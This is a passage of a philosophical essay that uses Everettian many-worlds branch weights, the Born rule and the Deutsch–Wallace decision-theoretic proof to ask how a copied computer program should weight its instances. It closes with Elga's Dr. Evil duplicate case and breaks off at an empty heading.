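# Everettian Branch Weight as a Model for Weighting Copies of an Agent

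## Branches, weights and copied programs

The physicist Hugh Everett III published the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1957. It holds that when a quantum measurement has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in a different part of one large physical universe. An experimenter who makes the measurement therefore has several successors, who read different results. Defenders of the interpretation, known as Everettians, usually weight each successor by its squared amplitude, a quantity determined by the physics, rather than weighting them all equally. They use these weights where other physicists use probabilities.

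A computer program can also have several successors. Someone saves the program's memory, loads it onto a second machine and lets both machines run. If the program is an agent, with beliefs about where it is and plans for what comes next, it faces a question much like the experimenter's about how much each successor should count. Everettians have a standard answer for branches, though they have argued for decades over its justification. There is no agreed answer for copies, which makes the Everettian one tempting to borrow.

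### One spin measurement

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) separates two roles of this state. When the system is left alone, its state changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures the system, the state also gives the probabilities of the results. If a particle can be in either of two states, it can also be in a superposition, which is a sum of the two states, each multiplied by a complex number called an amplitude.

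Spin gives the simplest example. It is a property of electrons and many other particles, something like rotation, and for an electron a measurement along any axis has two possible results, up and down. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, follow an experimenter, Alice, who prepares a particle with its spin up along a horizontal axis, x. That same state is an equal superposition of up and down along the vertical axis, z:

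$$|\uparrow_x\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\uparrow_z\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\downarrow_z\rangle$$

Alice now measures the spin along z. If the particle had been definitely up, her detector would have registered up and she would have read up, and likewise for down. Schrödinger's equation acts on each term of a sum separately, so the whole becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{spin up, Alice reads up}\rangle\,|E_1\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{spin down, Alice reads down}\rangle\,|E_2\rangle$$

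where $E_1$ and $E_2$ stand for the rest of the universe. Neither term contains an Alice who sees a blur of both results. One contains an Alice who reads up, the other an Alice who reads down.

Decoherence is what justifies talk of two Alices in two worlds. Terms of a superposition can ordinarily interfere with each other. When physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits, the state behind the barrier is a sum with one part for each slit, $\psi_1 + \psi_2$, and the probability that an atom lands at a given point is the square of the whole sum:

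$$|\psi_1 + \psi_2|^2 = |\psi_1|^2 + |\psi_2|^2 + \text{cross term}$$

The cross term can be positive or negative, so the probability of arrival is not simply the sum of the probabilities of arriving through each slit. While cross terms remain, we cannot treat the parts of the state as separate histories. In large objects they soon fade, because photons and air molecules bounce off the object and carry away traces of its position. The surroundings that go with one term (Alice's $E_1$) come to have almost no overlap with those that go with the other ($E_2$), and the cross term shrinks with that overlap. Wallace (2007), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, gives figures for a dust grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a superposition of two places 10⁻⁸ metres apart. Sunlight decoheres it in about 10⁻⁵ seconds, and the Earth's atmosphere in about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

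A branch is a part of the universal quantum state that evolves as a separate, roughly classical world because decoherence has suppressed its interference with the rest. Branching needs no extra law of nature, and Greaves (2003) stresses in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that it does not multiply mass or energy. Decoherence comes in degrees, so the number of branches is vague, and worked examples stipulate a specific number.

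### Branch weight and the Born rule

The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude. Each of Alice's two branches has amplitude 1/√2 and so weight 1/2. The Born rule, which physicists use whether or not they believe in many worlds, equates the probability of an outcome with the total weight of the branches where it occurs. Alice's probability is therefore 1/2 for up and 1/2 for down. If she had prepared the particle differently, the weights might have been 0.9 and 0.1.

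When a branch splits, the weights of the resulting branches add up to the weight of the original. Suppose that in Alice's up branch, which has weight 1/2, a second device measures another particle, whose state gives its two results weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Amplitudes multiply along a history, and so do their squares, so the up branch becomes two branches of weight 1/6 and 1/3, which total 1/2. The down branch keeps its weight of 1/2. Tappenden (2019), in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*, pictures a road of unit width that forks into narrower roads whose widths sum to one. Everett, in an unpublished manuscript, compared the observer to a dividing amoeba.

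Branch counting, the rival rule, gives every branch equal probability, whatever its weight. Its predictions are badly wrong. Saunders (2021) points out in *The Everett Interpretation* that after many repetitions of a spin measurement, most branches contain about as many ups as downs, no matter what the amplitudes were. Suppose up has weight 0.9 in each of ten measurements, and each sequence of results is one branch. Of the 1,024 branches, 252 have exactly five ups. That is about a quarter of the branches, yet their combined weight is only about 0.0015. Only 10 branches, about one in a hundred, have nine ups, but their combined weight is 0.39. Real experimenters find about nine ups in ten, as one would expect if probability followed branch weight rather than branch count.

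None of this explains why weight should count as probability when every outcome occurs. Greaves divides this question into two problems. The "incoherence problem" is to explain how talk of probability can make sense in a deterministic theory where every outcome is certain to happen somewhere. The "quantitative problem" is to explain why, if it does make sense, the probabilities should be the squared amplitudes. Both problems have counterparts for an agent that knows someone is about to copy it.

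### Copying a running program

A running program consists of its code and the current contents of its memory. If both are copied onto a second machine and run there, the program has two physical runs, called instances. At the moment of copying, the two instances have the same memories, and nothing in those memories shows which machine an instance is running on. An ordinary deterministic program would continue to behave identically on both machines if it received the same inputs, including clock readings and random numbers. In practice the inputs soon differ. For example, one machine may receive a message that the other doesn't. The memories then diverge, and there are two agents with a common history.

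This case closely resembles Alice's. Greaves offers a purely classical version of Alice's case when discussing whether she should feel uncertain before her measurement. Surgeons divide and transplant Alice's brain, and each of the two resulting people then gets a card naming a different spin result. Greaves sees "nothing particularly quantum-mechanical" in the argument, except that quantum mechanics makes it urgent.

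Copying a program also differs from branching. A second instance needs its own share of hardware and electricity. The two instances are in the same world and can send each other messages, which Alice's successors cannot do. Copying a file also involves no amplitude, so nothing in the physics of the two machines makes one instance two-thirds of the original and the other one-third.

### Three questions about weight

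Giving an instance a "weight" can mean answering any of three questions, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

Self-locating credence is an agent's degree of belief about which of several instances or branches it is, given full knowledge of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), which the physicist Lev Vaidman revised in June 2026, describes his thought experiment isolating this kind of uncertainty. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill before a quantum measurement, and assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B depending on the result. Each of the experimenter's successors wakes and, before opening their eyes, can sensibly wonder which room they are in. Under Vaidman's "Probability Postulate", the credence for A is proportional to the total weight of the worlds with outcome A. The pill only prolongs a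 period of uncertainty that occurs anyway. Sebens and Carroll put the decoherence time of ordinary room-temperature apparatus below 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought, so every observer has already branched before learning the result. A newly copied program that has received no new input is in the same position as the sleeper.

Before the split, an agent has to decide how much to provide for each successor. Greaves imagines an agent choosing whether to sign a form. If the agent signs, the spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which the agent hates, and the spin-down successor will get chocolate. If the agent doesn't sign, neither gets anything. The agent may know exactly what will happen in both branches and still have to decide how to weigh one successor's interests against the other's. An agent's caring weight for a successor measures how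 much the agent's present choices take account of what happens to that successor. Greaves holds that a rational Everettian's caring weights match the branch weights. She calls the opposing view, that one should care equally for each successor because all are equally real, "Egalitarianism".

Philosophers disagree about how these two questions are related. Tappenden ties caring to credence through regret. A successor who has not yet seen the result would have views on how to bet, and would regret it if the earlier self, the only one able to place the bet, had not done so. The earlier self should therefore care about the later self's betting judgement. Greaves accepts that this reasoning works but thinks it gets the order of explanation wrong. In her view, the agent favours the heavier successor because she cares more about that successor, not because of any later uncertainty about which branch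 she is in. If Greaves is right, a rule for credence among copies would not by itself settle how a program should provide for them.

*How much does each instance matter morally?* Suppose a technician can spare one of several instances some harm. Should the harm count in full, or only in proportion to the instance's weight? Caring weight describes how much an agent cares about each of its own successors, and the instances are not the technician's successors. Physics doesn't offer much of a precedent either, because everyone in a branch shares that branch's weight, so it drops out of any moral comparison they make among themselves. Nor can anyone feel it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vaidman says that he would see the same brightness however tiny his own "measure of existence", his term for weight. Copied programs, however, share one world with agents that nobody has copied.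 If weights that divide at each copying were moral weights, an owner would have the strange power to halve an instance's claim on everyone else by duplicating it. The literature on branching is almost entirely about credence and caring, and the comparison with copies mainly concerns those.

### Two copyings and two measurements

After a program is copied once, the main candidate rules agree that each of the two instances gets half the weight. They disagree after a second copying. Suppose a program is running on machine 1. An operator copies it onto machine 2, and later copies the program on machine 2 onto machine 3. Three instances are now running, numbered here by machine.

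Equal counting gives every instance of an agent the same weight, so each of the three instances gets 1/3. Inherited weight divides the parent's weight among its successors at each copying, and a run that continues on its old machine counts as one of those successors. With even shares, the first copying leaves 1/2 on machine 1 and 1/2 on machine 2. The second copying divides machine 2's half equally, so the final weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

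The two rules can lead to different beliefs and different actions. Suppose no instance has noticed the copying or received any input that distinguishes it from the others. Each instance's credence that it is on machine 1 should then be 1/3 under equal counting and 1/2 under inherited weight. The equal-counting result agrees with the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that an agent should give equal credence to being each of the agents in its world whose experience is the same as its own. For action, suppose that before any copying the program can reserve either five hours of computing time for instance 1 or four hours each for instances 2 and 3, and that it values hours in simple proportion. Under equal counting, the first option is worth 5/3 and the second 8/3, so the program should reserve time for instances 2 and 3. Under inherited weight, the same options are worth 2.5 and 2, so it should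 reserve time for instance 1.

Sebens and Carroll call the quantum version of this case "Once-or-Twice". Alice's device measures her particle along z. Her colleague Bob watches the results of a second device, which is connected to hers and measures another particle only if Alice's came out up. Alice has not yet looked at her result. There are three branches, one in which her particle was down, with amplitude 1/√2, and two in which it was up, with amplitude 1/2 each. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Alice's credence that her particle was down should be 1/2 according to the Born rule and 1/3 according to branch counting, the same two answers that the program had about machine 1.

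Saunders uses a tree of the same shape to argue that simple branch counting is incoherent as a rule for probabilities. It assigns "up" a probability of 1/2 after the first measurement and 2/3 after the second, although no "down" result has changed to "up". By the ordinary sum rule, the later probability of "up" should be the earlier probability of "up" times 1, plus the earlier probability of "down" times 0, which is still 1/2. A different counting rule avoids this problem by dividing each branch's probability evenly among its successors every time it splits. This rule is inherited weight with even shares, applied to branches, and Saunders finds it "if anything more intuitive" than simple branch counting.

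Saunders rejects the rule of splitting weight evenly at each branching. It agrees with the Born rule only where the amplitudes at each split are equal, and it would permit signalling faster than light. The neat match between the copied program and Once-or-Twice therefore depends partly on the example chosen. If Alice prepares her particle so that down has weight 0.9, the three branches weigh 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and an even split at each branching gives the wrong weights. The program has no corresponding preparation. The conservation of weight down the tree can be carried over from branches to copies, but the shares at each copying need another basis, since amplitudes determine them for branches. Even shares are the obvious guess, but still a guess.

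Whether the quantum answer carries over to copied programs depends on why Alice should give the down branch a weight of 1/2. The physicist David Deutsch and, after him, Wallace derive the branch weights from axioms about rational preference. Some of those axioms seem to apply to any agent with several successors. If the derivation rests on those axioms, a program has the same reason to give instance 1 a weight of 1/2. If it depends instead on amplitudes, or on the number of branches being vague, the model doesn't apply to the program.

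## The Deutsch–Wallace case for weighting branches by squared amplitude

Deutsch and Wallace's argument for branch weight starts from betting. Suppose that before Alice measures her particle's spin, a colleague offers her a bet in which she wins five dollars on up and loses five on down. She knows that one successor will gain and another will lose, so she weighs the gain against the loss when she decides whether to accept. Enough of these choices would show how much each outcome counts in her decisions. Deutsch and Wallace aim to prove that, for a rational agent who knows the quantum state, each outcome must count in proportion to its branch weight.

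The method comes from classical decision theory, where the statistician Leonard Savage proved a representation theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences among bets meet certain consistency conditions, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c). She then acts as if she had given each outcome a probability and each payoff a utility, a number for how much she values it, and always chose the bet with the highest expected utility. A bet's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Savage's theorem does not fix the probabilities. As Wallace (2009) points out in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, an agent who gives 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin breaks no rule of decision theory. Most theorists add a separate postulate, the Principal Principle, that an agent should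 match her degrees of belief to the objective probabilities she knows. The quantum theorem is stronger because it fixes the agent's probabilities and needs no extra postulate to connect them to the physics.

### Deutsch's games

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, imagines a player who knows the state of a quantum system and receives a payoff, in units of utility, equal to whatever number a measurement of the system yields. The value of the game is the sure payoff that the player would find as good as playing. Deutsch makes three main assumptions about values, none of which refers to probability. Additivity means that receiving two payoffs separately is as good as receiving their sum. Substitutibility means that replacing part of a compound game with another game of equal value doesn't change the value of the whole. Under the zero-sum rule, the value of playing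 banker, who pays out whatever the player receives, is minus the value of playing.

Suppose the possible results pay 2 and 6, with equal amplitudes, and call the value of the game V. If we subtract 8 from each payoff, the new game is worth V − 8 by additivity. Its payoffs are −6 and −2, the same two payoffs the banker has in the original game, but attached to opposite results. The result that paid 2 now pays −6, whereas it pays the banker −2. Deutsch's notation identifies a game only by its payoffs and their amplitudes, and the amplitudes are equal, so the new game is the banker's game, which is worth −V. Hence V − 8 = −V, and V is 4, the average of the two payoffs. An agent who values the game at the average is treating the two results as equally probable, and Deutsch calls this deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'".

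Substitutibility extends the result to any number of equal amplitudes. Unequal amplitudes need a further device. Suppose result x₁ has weight 2/3 and x₂ has weight 1/3. The experimenter couples the particle to an auxiliary system so that x₁ goes with two auxiliary results and x₂ with one, and all three combinations have amplitude 1/√3. A side game then pays +1 and −1 on the two combinations that contain x₁, and 0 on the third. The side game is worth nothing after either result, so adding it changes nothing. But the whole is now a game with three equal amplitudes and payoffs x₁ + 1, x₁ − 1 and x₂, so its value is

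$$\frac{(x_1+1)+(x_1-1)+x_2}{3}=\tfrac{2}{3}x_1+\tfrac{1}{3}x_2$$

which is what the Born rule gives. For weights that are not exact fractions, Deutsch squeezes the game between slightly better and slightly worse games whose weights are.

Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch's derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. In *Everettian Rationality* (2002), Wallace agreed that the proof looks suspect if a measurement has only one outcome, but argued that the flaw disappears if one assumes the many-worlds interpretation from the start, as Deutsch did without making it clear. Wallace did find an unstated premise in the proof, which he named measurement neutrality. It holds that an agent does not care how a device measures a given quantity on a given state, so long as the payoffs are the same. Deutsch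 needs this premise because his notation leaves out the device.

### Wallace's ten axioms

The 2009 proof derives measurement neutrality, which was previously an assumption. Alice now chooses among acts. An act includes everything from preparing the particle to paying out the winnings, and a single mathematical transformation of her branch's quantum state represents the whole act. A macrostate groups quantum states whose differences are too fine for her to control or care about. A reward is a coarser grouping of all the macrostates she considers equally good.

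Four of the axioms, the richness axioms, concern which acts are available to her.

- *Reward availability.* Whatever her situation, she can choose an act that gives all her successors any reward she likes.
- *Branching availability.* For any list of positive weights that add up to one, she can choose an act that produces branches with those weights.
- *Erasure.* If two states contain the same reward, there are acts that turn both into one and the same state. In effect, a successor can keep the money and throw away every record of how it was won.
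- *Problem continuity.* If an act is available, so is every act sufficiently similar to it.

The other six restrict her preferences.

- *Ordering.* Her preferences put the available acts in a single consistent order, with ties allowed.
- *Diachronic consistency.* She prefers now what all her successors will prefer later. If some successors will prefer one continuation and the rest will be indifferent, she prefers that continuation too.
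- *Macrostate indifference.* She does not care which exact quantum state she ends up in within a macrostate.
- *Branching indifference.* She does not care about branching that leaves every successor's reward unchanged.
- *State supervenience.* Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- *Solution continuity.* If she prefers one act to another, she still does after sufficiently small changes to both.

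Wallace regards ordering and diachronic consistency as conditions for being an agent at all. Deliberate action takes time and an Everettian agent branches constantly, so she could not carry out any plan if her earlier and later selves were generally in conflict. He defends most of the other requirements by ruling out two kinds of preference. Some preferences are impossible for a physical agent to act on, because nobody can tell apart arbitrarily similar acts or control how much branching occurs. Others concern artefacts of the mathematical model, and he includes any preference about the number of branches, since he holds that there is no such number. He defends state supervenience on the ground that two acts that differ only in what they would have done to some other initial state do not differ in any way that matters.

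He also constructs a small model in which an agent who follows the Born rule satisfies all ten axioms, so the axioms are consistent. The harder part is proving that any agent who satisfies them must follow the Born rule.

### The equivalence lemma, worked twice

The central step is a lemma that two acts are equally good if they give the same total weight to each reward. Take equal weights first. Act A pays Alice if her particle is up, and act B pays her if it is down. The resulting states are

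$$A:\quad \alpha\,|\uparrow\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\beta\,|\downarrow\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

$$B:\quad \alpha\,|\uparrow\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle+\beta\,|\downarrow\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle$$

Each successor now erases the record of the spin. Write $|0\rangle$ for the blank record that remains beside the reward and $|0'\rangle$ for the one that remains beside nothing:

$$A\text{ and erasure}:\quad \alpha\,|0\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\beta\,|0'\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

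$$B\text{ and erasure}:\quad \beta\,|0\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\alpha\,|0'\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

If α = β, these are the same state, and by state supervenience Alice is indifferent between them. Erasing makes no difference to anyone's reward. It may cause some branching, but branching indifference means that no successor minds. By diachronic consistency, Alice is therefore indifferent between A and A with erasure, and likewise for B. Transitivity joins the links, and she is indifferent between A and B. She would as soon bet on down as on up. (An erasure can also remove a difference of phase, so the amplitudes need only be equal in size.)

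Equal treatment of equal amplitudes follows from the axioms, though none of them mentions it, because two different bets can end in the same physical state. Wallace compares this with the old idea that the six faces of a die are equally probable because the die is symmetrical. But a real die lands on only one face, so something about the throw must have broken the symmetry, and the argument then needs a probability distribution over throws. In an Everettian measurement every outcome occurs, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

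Now take unequal weights. Act C pays Alice on up, where up has weight 2/3. Act D uses a different system with three equally weighted results and pays her on the first two:

$$C:\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,|\uparrow\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|\downarrow\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

$$D:\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|1\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|2\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|3\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

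In C, the successor who has the reward can make one more measurement, with two equally weighted results X and Y. Each new branch has amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2), which is √(1/3):

$$C\text{ and a further split}:\quad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|X\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|Y\rangle|\text{reward}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}}\,|\downarrow\rangle|\text{nothing}\rangle$$

That successor keeps the reward either way, so by branching indifference she does not mind the further split, and by diachronic consistency neither does Alice beforehand. After the split, the state differs from D's only in its labels, which erasure removes, so Alice is indifferent between C and D. The three branches of D are interchangeable, by the same reasoning as for A and B. A reward on one of two branches, with weight 2/3, is therefore worth the same as a reward on two of three equal branches.

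### Utilities and the Born rule theorem

The first of the next two lemmas is that Alice disregards an outcome only if its weight is zero. Suppose she did not care about an outcome of weight 0.15. She would then not care about a part of it with weight 0.1, and by the equivalence lemma she would not care about anything of weight 0.1. But she can divide her whole future into ten branches of that weight, so she would care about none of it and have no preferences.

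The second lemma is that more weight on the better of two rewards is always preferable. For example, one act might put weight 0.7 on the better reward and another might put 0.6 on it. By the equivalence lemma, Alice can think of both as acting on the same three branches, with weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both acts give the better reward on the first branch and the worse one on the third, but only the first act gives the better reward on the second branch. Alice's successor on that branch prefers the first act and her other two successors are indifferent, so by diachronic consistency Alice prefers it as well.

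Weights can now serve as a scale for utility. If a good reward R has utility 1 and a poor reward S has utility 0, any reward T that ranks between them has a utility equal to the weight u at which Alice is indifferent between T for certain and an act that yields R with weight u and S with weight 1 − u. For example, u might be 0.6, and an act might give R, S and T with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The successor who gets T is indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for the equivalent gamble. The exchange adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to R's weight and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to S's, which leaves R and S with 0.5 each. The original act is therefore as good as an even gamble between R and S, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The original act's expected utility is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

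The general result, called the Born rule theorem, is that Alice prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher, with branch weights in place of probabilities. The utilities depend on her own tastes, and the theorem fixes them only up to the choice of zero and unit. The two continuity axioms play a small part, ruling out rewards that are infinitely or only infinitesimally better than others and extending the theorem to acts with infinitely many possible rewards.

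### Why counting fails the axioms

Anyone who weights branches other than by squared amplitude must violate at least one axiom. For branch counting, Wallace gives an example with two acts. In A1, Alice measures a spin and receives a reward of utility r if it is up. In A2, she does the same, and then her successor in the up branch makes a further two-outcome measurement that affects nobody's reward. If we assume that branches can be counted, A1 has two branches, one with the reward, so a branch counter values it at r/2. A2 has three branches, two with the reward, so the branch counter values it at 2r/3. But the successor who makes the further measurement already has her reward and does not care about that measurement. If Alice's preferences agree with her successors', she should therefore be indifferent between A1 and A2. She is indifferent if she uses branch weights. If up has weight 1/2,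 the two rewarded branches of A2 have weight 1/4 each, and both acts are worth r/2.

The example shows that a branch counter must give up either branching indifference or diachronic consistency, but it doesn't show which. The same two axioms also rule out other proposals. For instance, David Albert's mock proposal to favour branches where the agent is fatter violates diachronic consistency.

Saunders's other counting rule divides probability evenly at every split. The A1 and A2 example does not count against it, because the rule gives r/2 for both acts. But the rule violates the axiom of state supervenience in the case of C and D. It values C's reward at r/2, with or without the further split, and D's at 2r/3, even though the two acts can end in the same physical state.

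Wallace (2005) uses this conflict to argue that branching needs weights. The paper, *Three kinds of branching universe*, is unpublished, and he keeps it online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. He imagines a universe that branches but has no amplitudes, so the tree of branches describes it completely. The erasure argument for A and B still works there, and makes the branches of any single split equally probable. Suppose a coin toss splits the world into heads and tails, and the heads branch then splits in two. Heads should have probability 1/2. If the same three final branches had come from one three-way split, heads should have probability 2/3. But after erasure the two histories end in the same state, so the agent has to value a bet on heads equally in both. No strategy can therefore satisfy the axioms in such a universe. Weights remove the contradiction, because a tree that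 ends in weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is physically different from one that ends in three weights of 1/3. Amplitudes thus enter the proof through state supervenience, because they determine when two acts have the same result.

### Care without uncertainty

This leaves open what the numbers measure. Alice knows before she looks that one successor will see up and another will see down. Saunders had argued that she should still feel uncertain, because she cannot expect to see both results at once and so must expect to see one without knowing which. Greaves rejects this on the grounds that a person can be uncertain only about a fact she does not know, and there is no fact about what Alice's only successor will see, because she has more than one. On Greaves's view, Alice will see each result, though no single successor will see both.

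Greaves holds that decision theory does not need uncertainty. An agent in Savage's theory weighs the interests of her many possible successors because she does not know which one will be real, whereas an Everettian does so because all her successors are real and all of them are her future. The formalism stays the same, with branches as its "states of the world" and degrees of care as its "probabilities".

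Greaves also argues that caring weights, like probabilities, can let experiments count as evidence. An Everettian who revises their beliefs in the wrong way will accept a series of bets that loses money in every branch, which is just as bad as the classical case, where the agent loses money whatever happens. She admits that this argument does not work against an agent who insists that measurement results are irrelevant to whether the theory is true.

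The proof is harder to defend if the agent isn't uncertain about which result will occur. If only one result is going to occur, it is hard to see why anyone should care how the measuring device works inside. But someone who cares about successors might care, since devices can differ in how many successors they produce. In the earlier example of a result with weight 2/3, if we idealise branches as countable, a direct measurement produces one branch for each result, while a measurement through Deutsch's auxiliary system produces two for the heavier result and one for the lighter. Egalitarians, who care equally for every successor, will therefore give the heavier result 2/3 when the auxiliary system is used but 1/2 when the measurement is direct. Deutsch uses measurement neutrality to carry the 2/3 over to the direct measurement, but egalitarians reject that assumption, and Greaves writes that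 insisting on it "merely begs the question" against their view.

Wallace's reply is the 2009 proof, in which measurement neutrality is a theorem rather than a premise. That answers the original charge. But the step from C to D uses branching indifference, which an Egalitarian has the same reason to reject, because she thinks the further split gives Alice one more successor with a reward. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is a definite number of successors to care about. Greaves agrees with Wallace that there isn't, and abandons Egalitarianism for that reason, but she still doubts that the proof compels anyone to accept the Born rule.

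Her own fallback is to take the rule as basic. People care about their future selves, but they have no deeper reason why the relations of memory and causation that link them to those selves should matter. She suggests that an Everettian can likewise say that to be rational just is to care in proportion to weight. The philosopher David Papineau had defended a similar stipulation on the ground that nobody can justify acting on ordinary probabilities either.

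### Price on uncertainty and on justice

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, denies that the two cases are on a par. He compares a probability to a mark on a map that shows where to find water. Using the mark to find water needs no further justification because that is its purpose, and the same is true of using probabilities to make decisions under uncertainty. Everettians, he argues, first have to show that their theory has anything like uncertainty. Price thinks an earlier version of Wallace's proof assumes it in the axioms without argument. One axiom, dominance, held that adding an outcome to an event makes the event more likely, unless that outcome is certain not to happen. Price objects that if every outcome happens, one could just as well call them all maximally likely, which would make the axiom false.

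The 2009 proof avoids that form of the objection. It starts from preferences among acts, without a relation of likelihood, and derives dominance as a lemma. But it relies instead on diachronic consistency, and Price's other objection bears on that assumption.

Price argues that the many-worlds interpretation "provides something new for agents to have preferences about". Only one of the possible futures in a classical gamble will exist, but all of them will in an Everettian gamble, and an agent might care about how good and bad fortune are distributed among them. Price stresses that decision theory has never required the things an agent cares about to be her own future experiences. Wallace reconstructs the resulting strategy as a "distributive-justice rule", under which the agent treats her successors as a just ruler would treat subjects and will not let one suffer badly even for great benefits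 to the rest.

Wallace replies that a suitable utility function can achieve most of this. Suppose an act gives a holiday, with utility 1, on branches of weight 0.99 and torture on branches of weight 0.01, while declining gives 0 on all of them. Alice will decline if torture has a utility below −99, and the axioms allow her to set it at −1,000 out of concern for the victim. If she holds that no weight is small enough to make the torture acceptable, she violates continuity, because an act with a sufficiently tiny weight of torture is physically almost the same as one with none. Wallace considers the physical case for continuity very strong, but adds that one could drop it, allow infinite disutilities and still keep the Born rule, though the mathematics would be harder.

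This deals with an agent who thinks suffering very bad, but not with one who objects to the inequality itself. Suppose Alice is indifferent between all her successors getting X and all of them getting Y, but dislikes some getting X and others Y. Utilities for X and Y alone can't represent that preference. Wallace discusses the opposite case, suggested by Adam Elga in a 2004 seminar, in which a student prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace asks what stops the successor who studies history from switching to physics, since that wouldn't harm the one who already studies it. If she would switch, the plan violates diachronic consistency. If she would not, then "history, as part of the plan" is a different and better reward than plain history, and the Born rule applies to the rewards described that way.

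The same answer works for inequality only if each successor cares about what happens in branches she can never observe. If only the original Alice cares, none of her successors will share her preference, and diachronic consistency rules it out. Price can therefore still challenge that axiom by asking why an agent who can survey all her successors should have no preference about the pattern they form together.

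In 2005 Wallace also raised a puzzle about weight against his own view. If a detector could show the weight of one's branch, no successor would have any reason to care about the reading, so by diachronic consistency it seems that Alice should not care about it beforehand either. He answers that in quantum mechanics a single branch has no weight of its own, because one can always describe it more finely and divide it. Weights belong to events, such as Alice's reading "up", so nobody could build the detector even in principle. Both this reply and the defence of branching indifference depend on the vagueness of branches.

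### Is the proof sound, and are the axioms compulsory?

Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II*, argues that the proof's axioms are not so reasonable that every rational agent must accept them. He had checked the proof line by line in a companion paper and found it mostly correct, with some errors that seem fixable. Wallace characterises "macrostate" and "reward" loosely, and Mandolesi thinks he relies on incompatible readings of them to defend different axioms. Some of the formal axioms also differ significantly from the informal versions that Wallace argues for.

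The 2009 paper came nine years before these criticisms and does not answer them, but it shows how much depends on the definition of "macrostate". Wallace notes that if every event counts as a macrostate, macrostate indifference already implies branching indifference. He thinks this is harmless because, in his view, the fine detail of the branching structure is not physical. Someone who doubts branching indifference will want to know why a principle that seemed to be only a matter of definition includes it.

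Mandolesi also suspects that the argument is circular. The proof needs well-behaved branches in which agents can place and collect bets. Decoherence supplies them only if one may ignore the parts of the quantum state where interference persists, and the usual reason for ignoring those parts is their tiny weight. This reason is good if weight already acts like probability, but that is what the proof is meant to establish. Greaves noted the same difficulty in 2004.

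In *Essay Review*, a discussion of Wallace's 2012 book on the many-worlds interpretation, Bacciagaluppi and Ismael are less troubled by the proof's failure to compel. In their view, the axioms can show that branch weight is a natural measure to use even if a rational agent could reject those axioms. They sketch a pragmatic alternative in which an Everettian bets according to the stable frequencies observed in her own branch, much as a casino does, and doesn't need to prove that any other policy would be irrational. They also point out that Everett had his own derivation, which involves no bets or rewards. He looked for a measure on branches that depends on their amplitudes and stays consistent as they divide, and squared amplitude is the only one. Consistency over time is, they observe, the crucial ingredient in both his argument and the Deutsch–Wallace proof, so anyone who rejects it loses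 both derivations.

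## The case for counting every copy equally

Wallace's axioms rule out counting branches, but some arguments for counting start from ordinary duplicates and don't involve amplitudes. The best known is in Elga's 2004 article *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, about what people should believe when they learn that someone has made a perfect duplicate of them.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

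In one thought experiment, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

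Dr. Evil might reply that he knows who he is because he remembers his youth as an evil mastermind. But he also knows that Dup has the same apparent memories. Elga concludes that the memories are good evidence about what happened to Dr. Evil, but not evidence that the person who has them is Dr. Evil. He compares the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in a car trunk and knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first awakening. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure what time it is, because he would remember no earlier awakening at either time.

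Under Elga's principle of Indifference, similar predicaments deserve equal credence. He calls two predicaments similar if they belong to the same possible world and are indistinguishable to the people in them. Dr. Evil should therefore give a credence of 1/2 to being Dup, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Indifference applies only to copies within one world. Elga thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to your actual situation and to that of a deluded brain in a vat in another possible world, because one world can be far more plausible than another. But if you are confident that your own world contains many such brains in exactly your state, Indifference implies that you are probably one of them.

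### The toss argument

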